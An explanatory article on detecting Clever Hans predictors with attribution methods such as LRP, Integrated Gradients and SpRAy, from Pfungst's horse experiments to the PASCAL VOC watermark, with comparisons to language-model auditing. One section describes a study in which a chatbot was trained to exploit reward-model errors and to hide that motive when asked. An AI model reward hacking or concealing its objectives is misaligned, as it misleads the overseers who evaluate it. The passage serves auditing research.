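# Clever Hans detection with attribution methods, and how far it anticipates the auditing of language models

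## What is a Clever Hans predictor, and what is a hidden objective?

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gets right answers by relying on an accidental feature of its data instead of the thing it is supposed to recognise. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who try to explain models' decisions (a field called explainable AI) have looked for Clever Hans predictors with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. More recently, other researchers have begun to audit language models for hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked. Both groups worry that a model can pass a test without having the ability or aim the testers had in mind.

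### The horse and the experiment

Hans belonged to a former mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, who had taught him for four years with elementary school methods. The horse answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add and multiply, read, know the calendar and name musical notes, even for certain strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. In September 1904 thirteen people, among them a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse over two days. They reported finding no intentional signals, and no unintentional ones of the kinds then familiar. They did not claim that Hans could think, though many readers took it that way.

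Stumpf then began a longer investigation and had Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker at his institute, run the experiments. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, reasoned that if the horse could really calculate, it should make no difference whether anybody present knew the answer. He therefore tested the same kinds of problem with and without a person who knew it. When he showed Hans number cards that no person could see, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the result, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst alternated the conditions throughout so that a tired or unsettled horse could not explain the failures.

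So Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but it was still unclear how he got it from them. Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a tiny amount, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this.

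Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and the horse tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until the fourteenth tap, and the horse tapped 14. In his words, "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". He could claim to have found the cue because he could use it to get any answer he chose, right or wrong.

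The blinders that von Osten first agreed to were too small, and Hans strained to see around them. In 39 of 108 trials with this pair, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have wrongly concluded that Hans needed no visual cue. Von Osten also believed that Hans could hear questions people merely thought, and he staged demonstrations that seemed to support this. In 20 trials in which he supposedly blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong, and in 28 trials in which he did not, every answer was right. When Pfungst repeated the demonstrations, he could not reproduce this pattern, and Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not even think the question.

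A horse that calculates and a horse that reads the questioner's posture tap the same number whenever the questioner knows the answer. More correct answers under that condition would not have shown whether Hans was calculating or reading posture, and examination by an expert in circus tricks did not show it either. Pfungst made progress by arranging situations in which the two explanations predicted different results.

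### From the horse to the classifier

The nearest counterpart of Hans in machine learning is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "junk" and "not junk". Developers usually train such a filter rather than write its rules by hand. They collect thousands of emails that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until its output matches the labels. They then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

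Suppose that most of the junk in the collection arrived at weekends. The day of the week is then a spurious cue, a feature of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A filter that relies on it is a Clever Hans predictor. It may do very well on the test, because developers usually take the test emails from the same collection, but it will do badly in a real inbox, where junk arrives every day. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about classifiers in general. Its main example is an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

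One way to catch such a filter is to check which parts of the email produced the verdict. An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. If the word "Saturday" in the date line gets a high score and the phrase "you have won a prize" gets almost none, the developers have reason to be suspicious. In a photograph the parts are pixels, and software can draw their scores as colours over the picture, producing a relevance map, or heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships, where the wheelhouse stands out on the map of one photograph and the sails or the bow stand out on others.

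An intervention tests a suspected explanation by changing the input or the model's internals. The developers of the spam filter could take a junk email from Saturday and change only the date, to Tuesday. If the verdict changes, it depended on the date. Attribution is roughly like Pfungst's observation of von Osten's head, which suggested that the jerk was the cue, and intervention is like his deliberate imitation of the jerk, which confirmed it.

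How much a tester can do also depends on access. With black-box access, a tester can only send emails to the filter and read the verdicts. With white-box access, the tester can also read the numbers the filter computes on the way to a verdict. Changing the date on an email requires only black-box access, which is all Pfungst had with Hans. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, requires white-box access because it works backwards through the model's internal computations.

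### "Horses" in music software

Some years before 2019, the term "horse" was already in use in music information retrieval (MIR), which includes software that recognises the genre, mood or rhythm of a recording. Bob Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, tested three leading systems in two experiments that he compared to the controlled tests of Clever Hans. The word confused some conference colleagues, so in a message to them, *On horses in MIR*, Sturm (2014) quoted his own definition of a horse as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat while "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)".

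*How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, which Sturm later wrote for general readers, describes a system that sorted recordings into seven rhythms, such as waltz or cha-cha, with 88% accuracy. In that collection each rhythm went closely with a particular tempo, so a program that measured only speed could appear to recognise rhythm. A waltz played slightly faster is still a waltz, but when the experimenters slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings, the system did no better than chance. Another system had labelled ten genres with 82% accuracy. Sturm's team had it judge random computer-generated compositions and kept the ones it rated as perfect examples of a genre such as disco. Human listeners could not recognise any of the genres in them. The experimenters had produced the labels without the musical features that were supposed to justify them, much as Pfungst had made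 Hans tap 20 for 13.

For both demonstrations, Sturm needed only black-box interventions and a good guess about the cue, not relevance maps. He also pointed out that a horse may be adequate for some applications, since a user who only plays music at standard tempos might never notice the difference. The complaint behind the metaphor slightly predates it. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments (2023)*, a review of the field's methods, credits a 2013 paper by Sturm with the argument that accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a system recognises genre or relies on irrelevant factors.

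Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, an analysis of one ballroom-dance classifier, remarks that the case of Clever Hans would have been simple if somebody could have asked the horse how he did it. The classifier could not be asked either, because its only input was ten seconds of sound, encoded as 220,500 numbers, and its only output was the name of a dance.

### Language models and hidden objectives

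People can ask a language model Sturm's question. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A user who wonders why a chatbot gave some answer can ask it and will get a fluent reply, but nothing in how the model produces text guarantees that the reply is true.

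Much of a chatbot's manner comes from a later stage of training, in which a second program, called a reward model, grades its answers. Developers train the reward model to imitate human judgement, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model makes consistent errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a deliberately built example. Researchers taught a chatbot that reward models make 52 errors, all invented, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The chatbot would add chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when asked why, would answer vaguely that it gave the dish depth of flavour.

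The researchers had also trained the chatbot never to admit the actual reason, which was to get a high score from the reward model. The pursuit of high scores is therefore a hidden objective. They call it an objective, and not just 52 bad habits, because the chatbot also exploited errors on the list that nobody had directly trained it to exploit. Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what its developers want from it, and an alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired objectives. Anthropic planted this objective so that teams of auditors could practise finding hidden objectives.

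Research on Clever Hans predictors and research on hidden objectives both use the phrase "right for the wrong reasons", but with somewhat different meanings. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses it as another name for the Clever Hans effect. The paper studies unsupervised models, which learn from data that nobody has labelled for the task. One such model correctly judged the chest X-rays of two COVID-19 patients to be similar, but it relied on text printed on both images. Anthropic applies the phrase to AI systems that understand how their developers grade them and show the developers what they want to see "while knowingly violating our intent". The wrong reason in the X-ray case is a feature of the input, whereas in Anthropic's usage it is a motive, together with some grasp of the test. A classifier that reads a label in the corner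 of a picture can be explained without either, and Hans himself misled people without intending to.

### What "precursor" could mean

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, have already compared Pfungst's test and the horse classifier with a new tool that turns the internal states of language models into English sentences. They argue that all three cases raise the problem of a correct result whose cause remains unexplained. But calling the search for Clever Hans predictors a precursor of language model auditing could mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

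"Anticipates" could mean that the same idea appeared earlier. Readers can check this by comparing what the two sets of researchers set out to find and how they reasoned. This is also the easiest claim to make without good grounds, because almost any sceptical experiment anticipates almost any other if both are described loosely enough, and Pfungst would then count as a precursor of everyone mentioned so far.

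"Anticipates" could mean that the earlier work influenced the later. Resemblance is weak evidence of that, and a stronger case needs a record, such as citations, researchers who moved from one field to the other, or statements by the later researchers about where they got a method. Coming first isn't enough either. Sturm was writing about "horses" five years before Lapuschkin and colleagues published their paper, yet they present the term as one from psychology.

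Or it could mean that the attribution methods used to detect Clever Hans predictors also help in auditing language models. Experiments could settle this by testing whether auditors who have these methods find a hidden objective more often, or sooner, than auditors who don't. A method from image classification might help auditors who know nothing of the earlier research, or be useless to auditors who know it well.

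## How does attribution trace a decision back to the input?

A simple spam filter could add 3 points for the word "prize", subtract 2 if the sender is in the user's address book, and label the email junk if the total is above zero. We can explain its verdicts without a special method, because the sum shows how much each part contributed. The same is true of any linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Neural networks are harder to explain because they pass their sums through several layers, with a nonlinear step after each. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a way to extend the kind of explanation available for linear models to neural networks.

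### From the input to the score

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative totals with zero. The calculation from the input to the output is called the forward pass.

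Imagine a tiny network that scores photographs for the category "horse". It has only two inputs: $x_1$ measures how clearly a horse shape is visible, and $x_2$ measures how clearly a source tag is visible in the corner. In one photograph $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The network has two hidden units (units between input and output) and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1) = 3$$

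$$\text{output} = h_1 + 2h_2 = 9$$

The tag raises both hidden units. The horse shape raises the first and lowers the second, and the second unit counts double. An attribution method has to divide the 9 points between the horse and the tag.

### Sending the score back

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which divides the score one layer at a time, starting from the output. The output unit has a relevance equal to its score, here 9. LRP distributes this relevance among the units that fed the output unit, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then repeats this step for each of those units, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the input.

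Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, which is the value of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Write $z_j$ for the total that $j$ received, including any bias, and $R_j$ for the relevance of $j$. The basic rule is then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

In the example, $h_1$ contributed 3 of the 9 points and $h_2$ contributed 6, so their relevances are 3 and 6. The total of 3 in $h_1$ came from 1 for the horse and 2 for the tag, so $h_1$ passes 1 to the horse and 2 to the tag. The total of 3 in $h_2$ came from −1 for the horse and 4 for the tag, so $h_2$ passes −1/3 of its relevance to the horse, which is −2, and 4/3 to the tag, which is 8. Adding up what each input received gives −1 for the horse and 10 for the tag. According to the basic rule, the network classified this photograph as a horse because of the tag, and the horse itself counted slightly against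 that classification.

The two scores add up to 9. Bach and colleagues made this conservation property the core of their definition. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to the output. When a network has biases, they absorb some of the relevance, and the input scores sum to the output minus the biases' share.

Conservation does not determine how to divide the score, though. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input gets a share according to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares still sum to the output, but they all have the same sign, so an input that counted against the decision appears to have supported it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

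In one of their first experiments, they knew roughly what a good map should look like. They trained a classifier to detect polygons in image tiles, with circles as a distraction. The maps were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. On ordinary photographs, the maps showed less desirable behaviour. Blue sky seemed to contribute to the "aeroplane" classification, and the cat classifier responded to wood and plaster that resembled fur.

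### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule has a practical problem. Suppose a unit received +100 from one input and −99.9 from another, leaving a total of 0.1, and has a relevance of 1. The rule would divide by 0.1 and send back +1,000 and −999. These still sum to 1, but they would swamp everything else on the map. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number to the size of the total before dividing:

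$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The drawback of adding $\varepsilon$ is that some relevance disappears at every layer. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which is large for a network this small, the output unit in the example divides by 10 instead of 9 and passes back 2.7 and 5.4. Each hidden unit then divides by 4 instead of 3. The inputs receive relevances of (−0.675, 6.75), which sum to 6.075 instead of the output's 9.

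The alpha-beta rule avoids very small denominators by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \alpha \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{P_j} R_j + \beta \sum_j \frac{\min(z_{ij}, 0)}{N_j} R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $\max(z_{ij}, 0)$ keeps a contribution only if it is positive, and $\min(z_{ij}, 0)$ only if it is negative. $P_j$ and $N_j$ are the totals of the positive and the negative contributions to unit $j$, and the factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ let the user choose how much each part counts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance. In the example, $h_1$ still passes 1 to the horse and 2 to the tag, but $h_2$ passes all 6 of its points to the tag because the horse's contribution to $h_2$ was negative. The result is (1, 8), which again sums to 9.

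All three rules give the tag by far the larger score, so any of them would alert a developer looking for spurious cues. The rules differ on whether the horse helped. The network is small enough to check this by running it on every combination of cues. With neither cue the score is 0, with only the horse it is 1, with only the tag it is 10, and with both it is 9. So the horse adds a point when the tag is absent and subtracts one when it is present. The alpha-beta result matches adding the horse first and then the tag (1, then 8 more), while the basic rule's result matches the opposite order (10, then 1 less). This correspondence depends on the simplicity of the example and would not hold in general. But the example shows that two maps can conflict even when neither contains an arithmetic mistake. It also shows that a map made with $\beta = 0$ can't display evidence against a decision.

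In practice, researchers choose different rules for different networks and layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses the epsilon rule for the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the layers below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the epsilon rule for their horse classifier, and alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for networks that play Atari games. The black background in these games has the value zero, so multiplying it by any weight gives zero, and it could never receive relevance. For the lowest layers, the researchers therefore switched to a rule that distributes relevance according to the weights alone.

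### What would change the score, and what made it up

An older approach uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example both hidden units are active, so the network reduces to $5x_2 - x_1$, and the gradient is (−1, 5). If the tag became clearer, from 2 to 2.1, the score would rise by 0.5.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, meaning how the output would change if the input changed. Attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to the output, which the gradient doesn't show. The gradient's two numbers sum to 4, not to the score of 9, and they would be the same for a photograph in which both cues were twice as strong and the score was 18. Lapuschkin and colleagues draw the same distinction when explaining why they preferred LRP to sensitivity analysis.

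The difference matters to anyone looking for a watermark. In a photograph with the horse but no tag, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The gradient for the tag is 1, because adding a tag would raise the score, so a sensitivity map could highlight an empty corner. The basic LRP rule gives the tag 0, because an absent tag contributed nothing. A developer might want to know both, but should not confuse them.

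Multiplying each gradient by its input turns the first kind of answer into something like the second. For the original photograph, this gives (−1 × 1, 5 × 2) = (−1, 10), the same result as the basic LRP rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that the two methods agree for networks with piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, as long as the stabiliser is negligible and the calculation includes the biases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also derives the equivalence for ReLU networks. In such networks, LRP therefore mostly adds the freedom to choose other rules, such as alpha-beta, when gradients give poor maps.

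### Integrated Gradients

Gradients also fail when a network's output has reached a plateau. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give $x$ no credit for a rise that it alone caused. The basic LRP rule also gives $x$ zero here, because the bias of 1 absorbs the whole score, although the paper credits LRP with avoiding this problem.

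Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way. If $x'$ is the baseline and $F$ the network, input $i$ receives

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

On the plateau example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it plays the same role as conservation in LRP. Software approximates the integral with a sum. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought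 the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For the horse photograph, a baseline with neither cue again gives (−1, 10), because both hidden units stay active along the whole path. A baseline with the horse but no tag gives (0, 8). The horse scores zero because it is the same in the baseline and the photograph, and the scores now account for the rise from 1 to 9 instead of the whole 9. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, after checking that the network gives it a score near zero. With that baseline, however, a pixel that is black in the photograph always scores zero, much like the background in the Atari games.

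| Method | Horse | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (1 and 0) | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (epsilon 1) | −0.675 | 6.75 | 6.075 |
| Gradient | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither cue | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with horse only | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Another option is to add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the results. For the example this gives (0, 9), halfway between the results of the two orders discussed above. The idea comes from the economics of sharing costs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to their own method, but object that it takes too much computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and an enormous number of possible orders. They also worry that it gives the network mixtures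 of the input and the baseline unlike anything it saw in training.

The main complaint about LRP in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" is that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different attributions. The paper's example is a pair of networks that differ only in where they subtract 1, and both output 1 for the input (3, 1). A version of LRP that gives biases no share produces (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. If the biases do absorb their share, both networks get (3, −1). How serious the complaint is therefore depends on the rule, and also on the purpose. Identical scores make sense for someone who only cares how the output depends on the input, but someone who wants to know which internal parts produced the output might expect different networks to get different scores.

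Integrated Gradients also revealed Clever Hans faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs, such as a number or a date. The model treated the word "charles" as a sign that the question needed a yes or no answer. In a chemistry model, several atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to find a flaw in the network's design.

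### What transformers required

Large language models are transformers, and the original LRP rules do not fit two components of transformers well. The first is attention, which combines information from different words. To process "it" in "the horse stopped because it was tired", the model compares "it" with the other words and uses a function called softmax to turn the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds up information from the words according to these weights. The second is the normalisation layer, which rescales the values inside the network to keep them in a manageable range.

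Attention multiplies the weight on a word by the information taken from it, and both depend on the input. If the two are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but gradient times input assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24. Normalisation has the opposite effect. Doubling all the values that enter a normalisation layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient times input assigns them almost no relevance in total.

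*XAI for Transformers* (2022) deals with both problems by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while the relevance travels back. This restores conservation and is easy to program, since it amounts to gradient times input with those quantities held constant. But while the map can show what information the model took from "horse", it can't show which words made the model attend to "horse". A word that affects the verdict only by directing attention to other words receives no relevance.

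Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. When the network multiplies a weight by a piece of information, their rule gives half the relevance to each, so that 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 6 and 6. For the softmax step, let $x_i$ be the comparison score of word $i$, $s_i$ the weight that softmax gives it and $R_i$ the relevance that this weight has received. The comparison score then receives

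$$x_i \left( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \right)$$

The bracket is the amount by which a word's relevance exceeds its proportional share. Achtibat and colleagues accept that this step does not fully conserve relevance, because softmax assigns weights even when every comparison score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. For normalisation layers they pass the relevance through unchanged, as the 2022 method in effect did, and they derive this rule mathematically.

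In a test that removed words in order of their attribution scores and tracked the model's confidence, AttnLRP scored 10.93 with the language model Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, against 7.85 for the 2022 rules, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. On an image transformer, most of the gain over the 2022 rules came from the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions and reduces noise, rather than from the new treatment of attention. Adding the gamma rule raised the 2022 rules' score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to the 6.19 that AttnLRP reached with the same rule.

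Because relevance passes through every layer, AttnLRP also scores units inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 the phrase "The ice bear lives in the", and it continued with "Arctic". They traced this to a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched that unit off and strongly boosted another one connected with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store, which confirmed that the units affected the output.

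Researchers have since kept revising the rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the layers between the attention steps. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing methods lack positional attribution, the credit given to a word's position rather than its identity. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to write new code for each type of network. Its method works on the record of elementary operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

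Researchers also regularly use LRP on language models. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find units that matter for particular languages in multilingual models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that handle images and text, to reduce false statements. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs a version of AttnLRP on forecasting models in a single backward pass.

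Researchers have not settled on one way to treat attention. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much each internal component matters, holds the attention weights constant, as was done in 2022. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists current methods that hold the weights constant, including one from 2026, and others that do not. Two researchers can therefore both report using LRP on the same language model and sentence, yet credit different words.

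## How were the horse classifier and its watermark exposed?

The researchers who developed LRP found the horse classifier while comparing how much two kinds of image-recognition software relied on the object in a photograph and how much on its surroundings. They reported the comparison in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016. Its first author, Sebastian Bach, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues ran further tests on the same two classifiers and used a procedure for examining thousands of relevance maps at once.

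### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to rank image classifiers. Its labels record which of 20 categories, such as horse, boat or sofa, appear in each photograph.

One competitor was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It measures the patterns in many small patches of a photograph, compares them with 256 typical patterns from the training images, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. It does this separately for the whole photograph and for seven parts of it. A linear model for each category turns the numbers into a score. Because each part has its own numbers, the model can give extra weight to a pattern in one part of the picture.

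The other model was a deep neural network that had already learned to sort images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, into 1,000 categories. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

They scored both classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain a category above those that don't. Across all 20 categories, the network averaged 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. For horses, however, the two scored nearly the same, even though the relevance maps suggested that they did not recognise horses equally well.

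| Category | Fisher vector score | Network score | Main relevance, Fisher vector | Main relevance, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Bottom-left corner | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture, some grass | Outline of the sheep |

The researchers found a small source tag with a copyright notice in the bottom-left corner of the horse photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags, and all of these came from one online archive of horse pictures. The Fisher vector maps still had a bright corner when averaged over many horse photographs, so the first map was not a one-off result. Both the training and test images contained the tags, so using them improved the classifier's test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

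The tag appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs, so it cannot by itself explain the classifier's score of 80%. Many of the other horse photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles.

To measure such habits across whole categories, the researchers used the rectangles that PASCAL VOC supplies around each object. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the rectangle by the average inside it:

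$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance per pixel outside}}{\text{average relevance per pixel inside}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that a background pixel received, on average, half as much relevance as a pixel in the rectangle. The measure is rough, because a rectangle around an aeroplane at take-off also contains a lot of sky. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, with boats and aeroplanes among the highest. In one picture of a shipwreck on dry land, the network still found evidence of a boat in the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against a boat and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

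### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

A bright corner on a map suggests that the tag drove the decision, but it could also be an artefact of the attribution method. To check, the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared. The network's prediction and map hardly changed.

They also placed a Ferrari on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it found one when they added the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this as a change from "car" to "horse". More precisely, the horse detector, one of the classifier's 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, switched from no to yes.

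Adding the tag to a picture of a car is the more convincing of the two tests. When the tag is removed from a horse picture, the classifier might fail because the edit itself disturbed it. It is much harder to explain away the result when adding the tag to a picture with no horse makes the classifier label it "horse". Pfungst's deliberate signals to Hans had served the same purpose.

These edits cover only individual photographs, so for broader evidence Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse photographs in the test set into those with a tag and those without. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged photographs, while the network's results differed little between the two groups. If the tagged photographs had been easier to classify, the network should have done better on them too. Researchers challenged the watermark explanation in 2026,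 but the edits and this comparison are the main evidence that its critics have to account for.

Of the two classifiers, only the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that its separate summaries for parts of the picture encouraged it to rely on whatever regularly appeared in one place. They also point out that PASCAL VOC is small, while the network had already seen many animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them because the classifiers differed in both design and training photographs. The network was fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition.

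### Sorting relevance maps with SpRAy

The researchers found the tag because somebody looked at the right map and wondered about its corner. Nobody can do that carefully for thousands of photographs in 20 categories. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each. It works as follows:

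1. Compute a relevance map for every photograph of one category.
2. Bring the maps to one size. The researchers laid a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each map and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph. The software links each map to the few maps most similar to it. The number of these neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps.
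4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links.
5. Put the eigenvalues in order and look for a large gap. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the estimated number of strategies.
6. Divide the maps into clusters with a standard method such as k-means, using coordinates that come from the same calculation.
7. Have a person inspect the photographs and maps in each cluster.

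The eigenvalues do the counting. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. Now give every map a number $x_i$. The Laplacian $L$ replaces each number with the sum of its differences from the numbers of the linked maps:

$$(Lx)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)$$

For certain sets of numbers, this has the same effect as multiplying all of them by one constant. Such a constant is an eigenvalue.

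Suppose six maps form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group and no links between the groups. If each map in one group has the number 1 and each map in the other has 0, linked maps have the same number, so all the differences between them are zero and the eigenvalue is zero. The same happens with the 1s and 0s swapped. In general, a graph has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group, and the six eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

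Real maps rarely separate so neatly. If a single link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled the Laplacian to compare categories with different numbers of photographs.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four strategies:

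- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright (portrait) photographs
- detecting wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding event
- detecting a source tag in wide (landscape) photographs

The tag appears in two clusters because SpRAy compares where relevance falls in the frame, not what it falls on. Clusters therefore don't correspond exactly to strategies, and two different cues in the same place might end up in one cluster.

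The researchers also ran the procedure on the network's relevance maps for horses and on the horse photographs. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The procedure arranged the photographs by colour and scene because the tag covers too few pixels to matter. The tag stands out only after the relevance maps have filtered out everything the classifier ignored.

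SpRAy can also help decide which categories to inspect first. When the researchers ranked all 20 by their second-smallest eigenvalue, horses came first for the Fisher vector classifier and boats second. Comparing the two classifiers' scores would instead have pointed them to birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores differed most, and away from horses, boats and aeroplanes, where the scores were similar.

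Scores can also mislead about why a classifier succeeds. The network was better at finding horses in photographs with hurdles, but its maps showed relevance on the horses and the riders' knees rather than on the hurdles. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, so these pictures show the animal in an upright pose that the network recognised easily.

### The aeroplane padding

In the horse case, SpRAy recovered a fault that the researchers already knew about. This was a useful check, but it did not show that SpRAy could find new faults. The stronger evidence comes from the aeroplane images, where SpRAy found a fault in the network, which until then had looked like the sound one of the two models.

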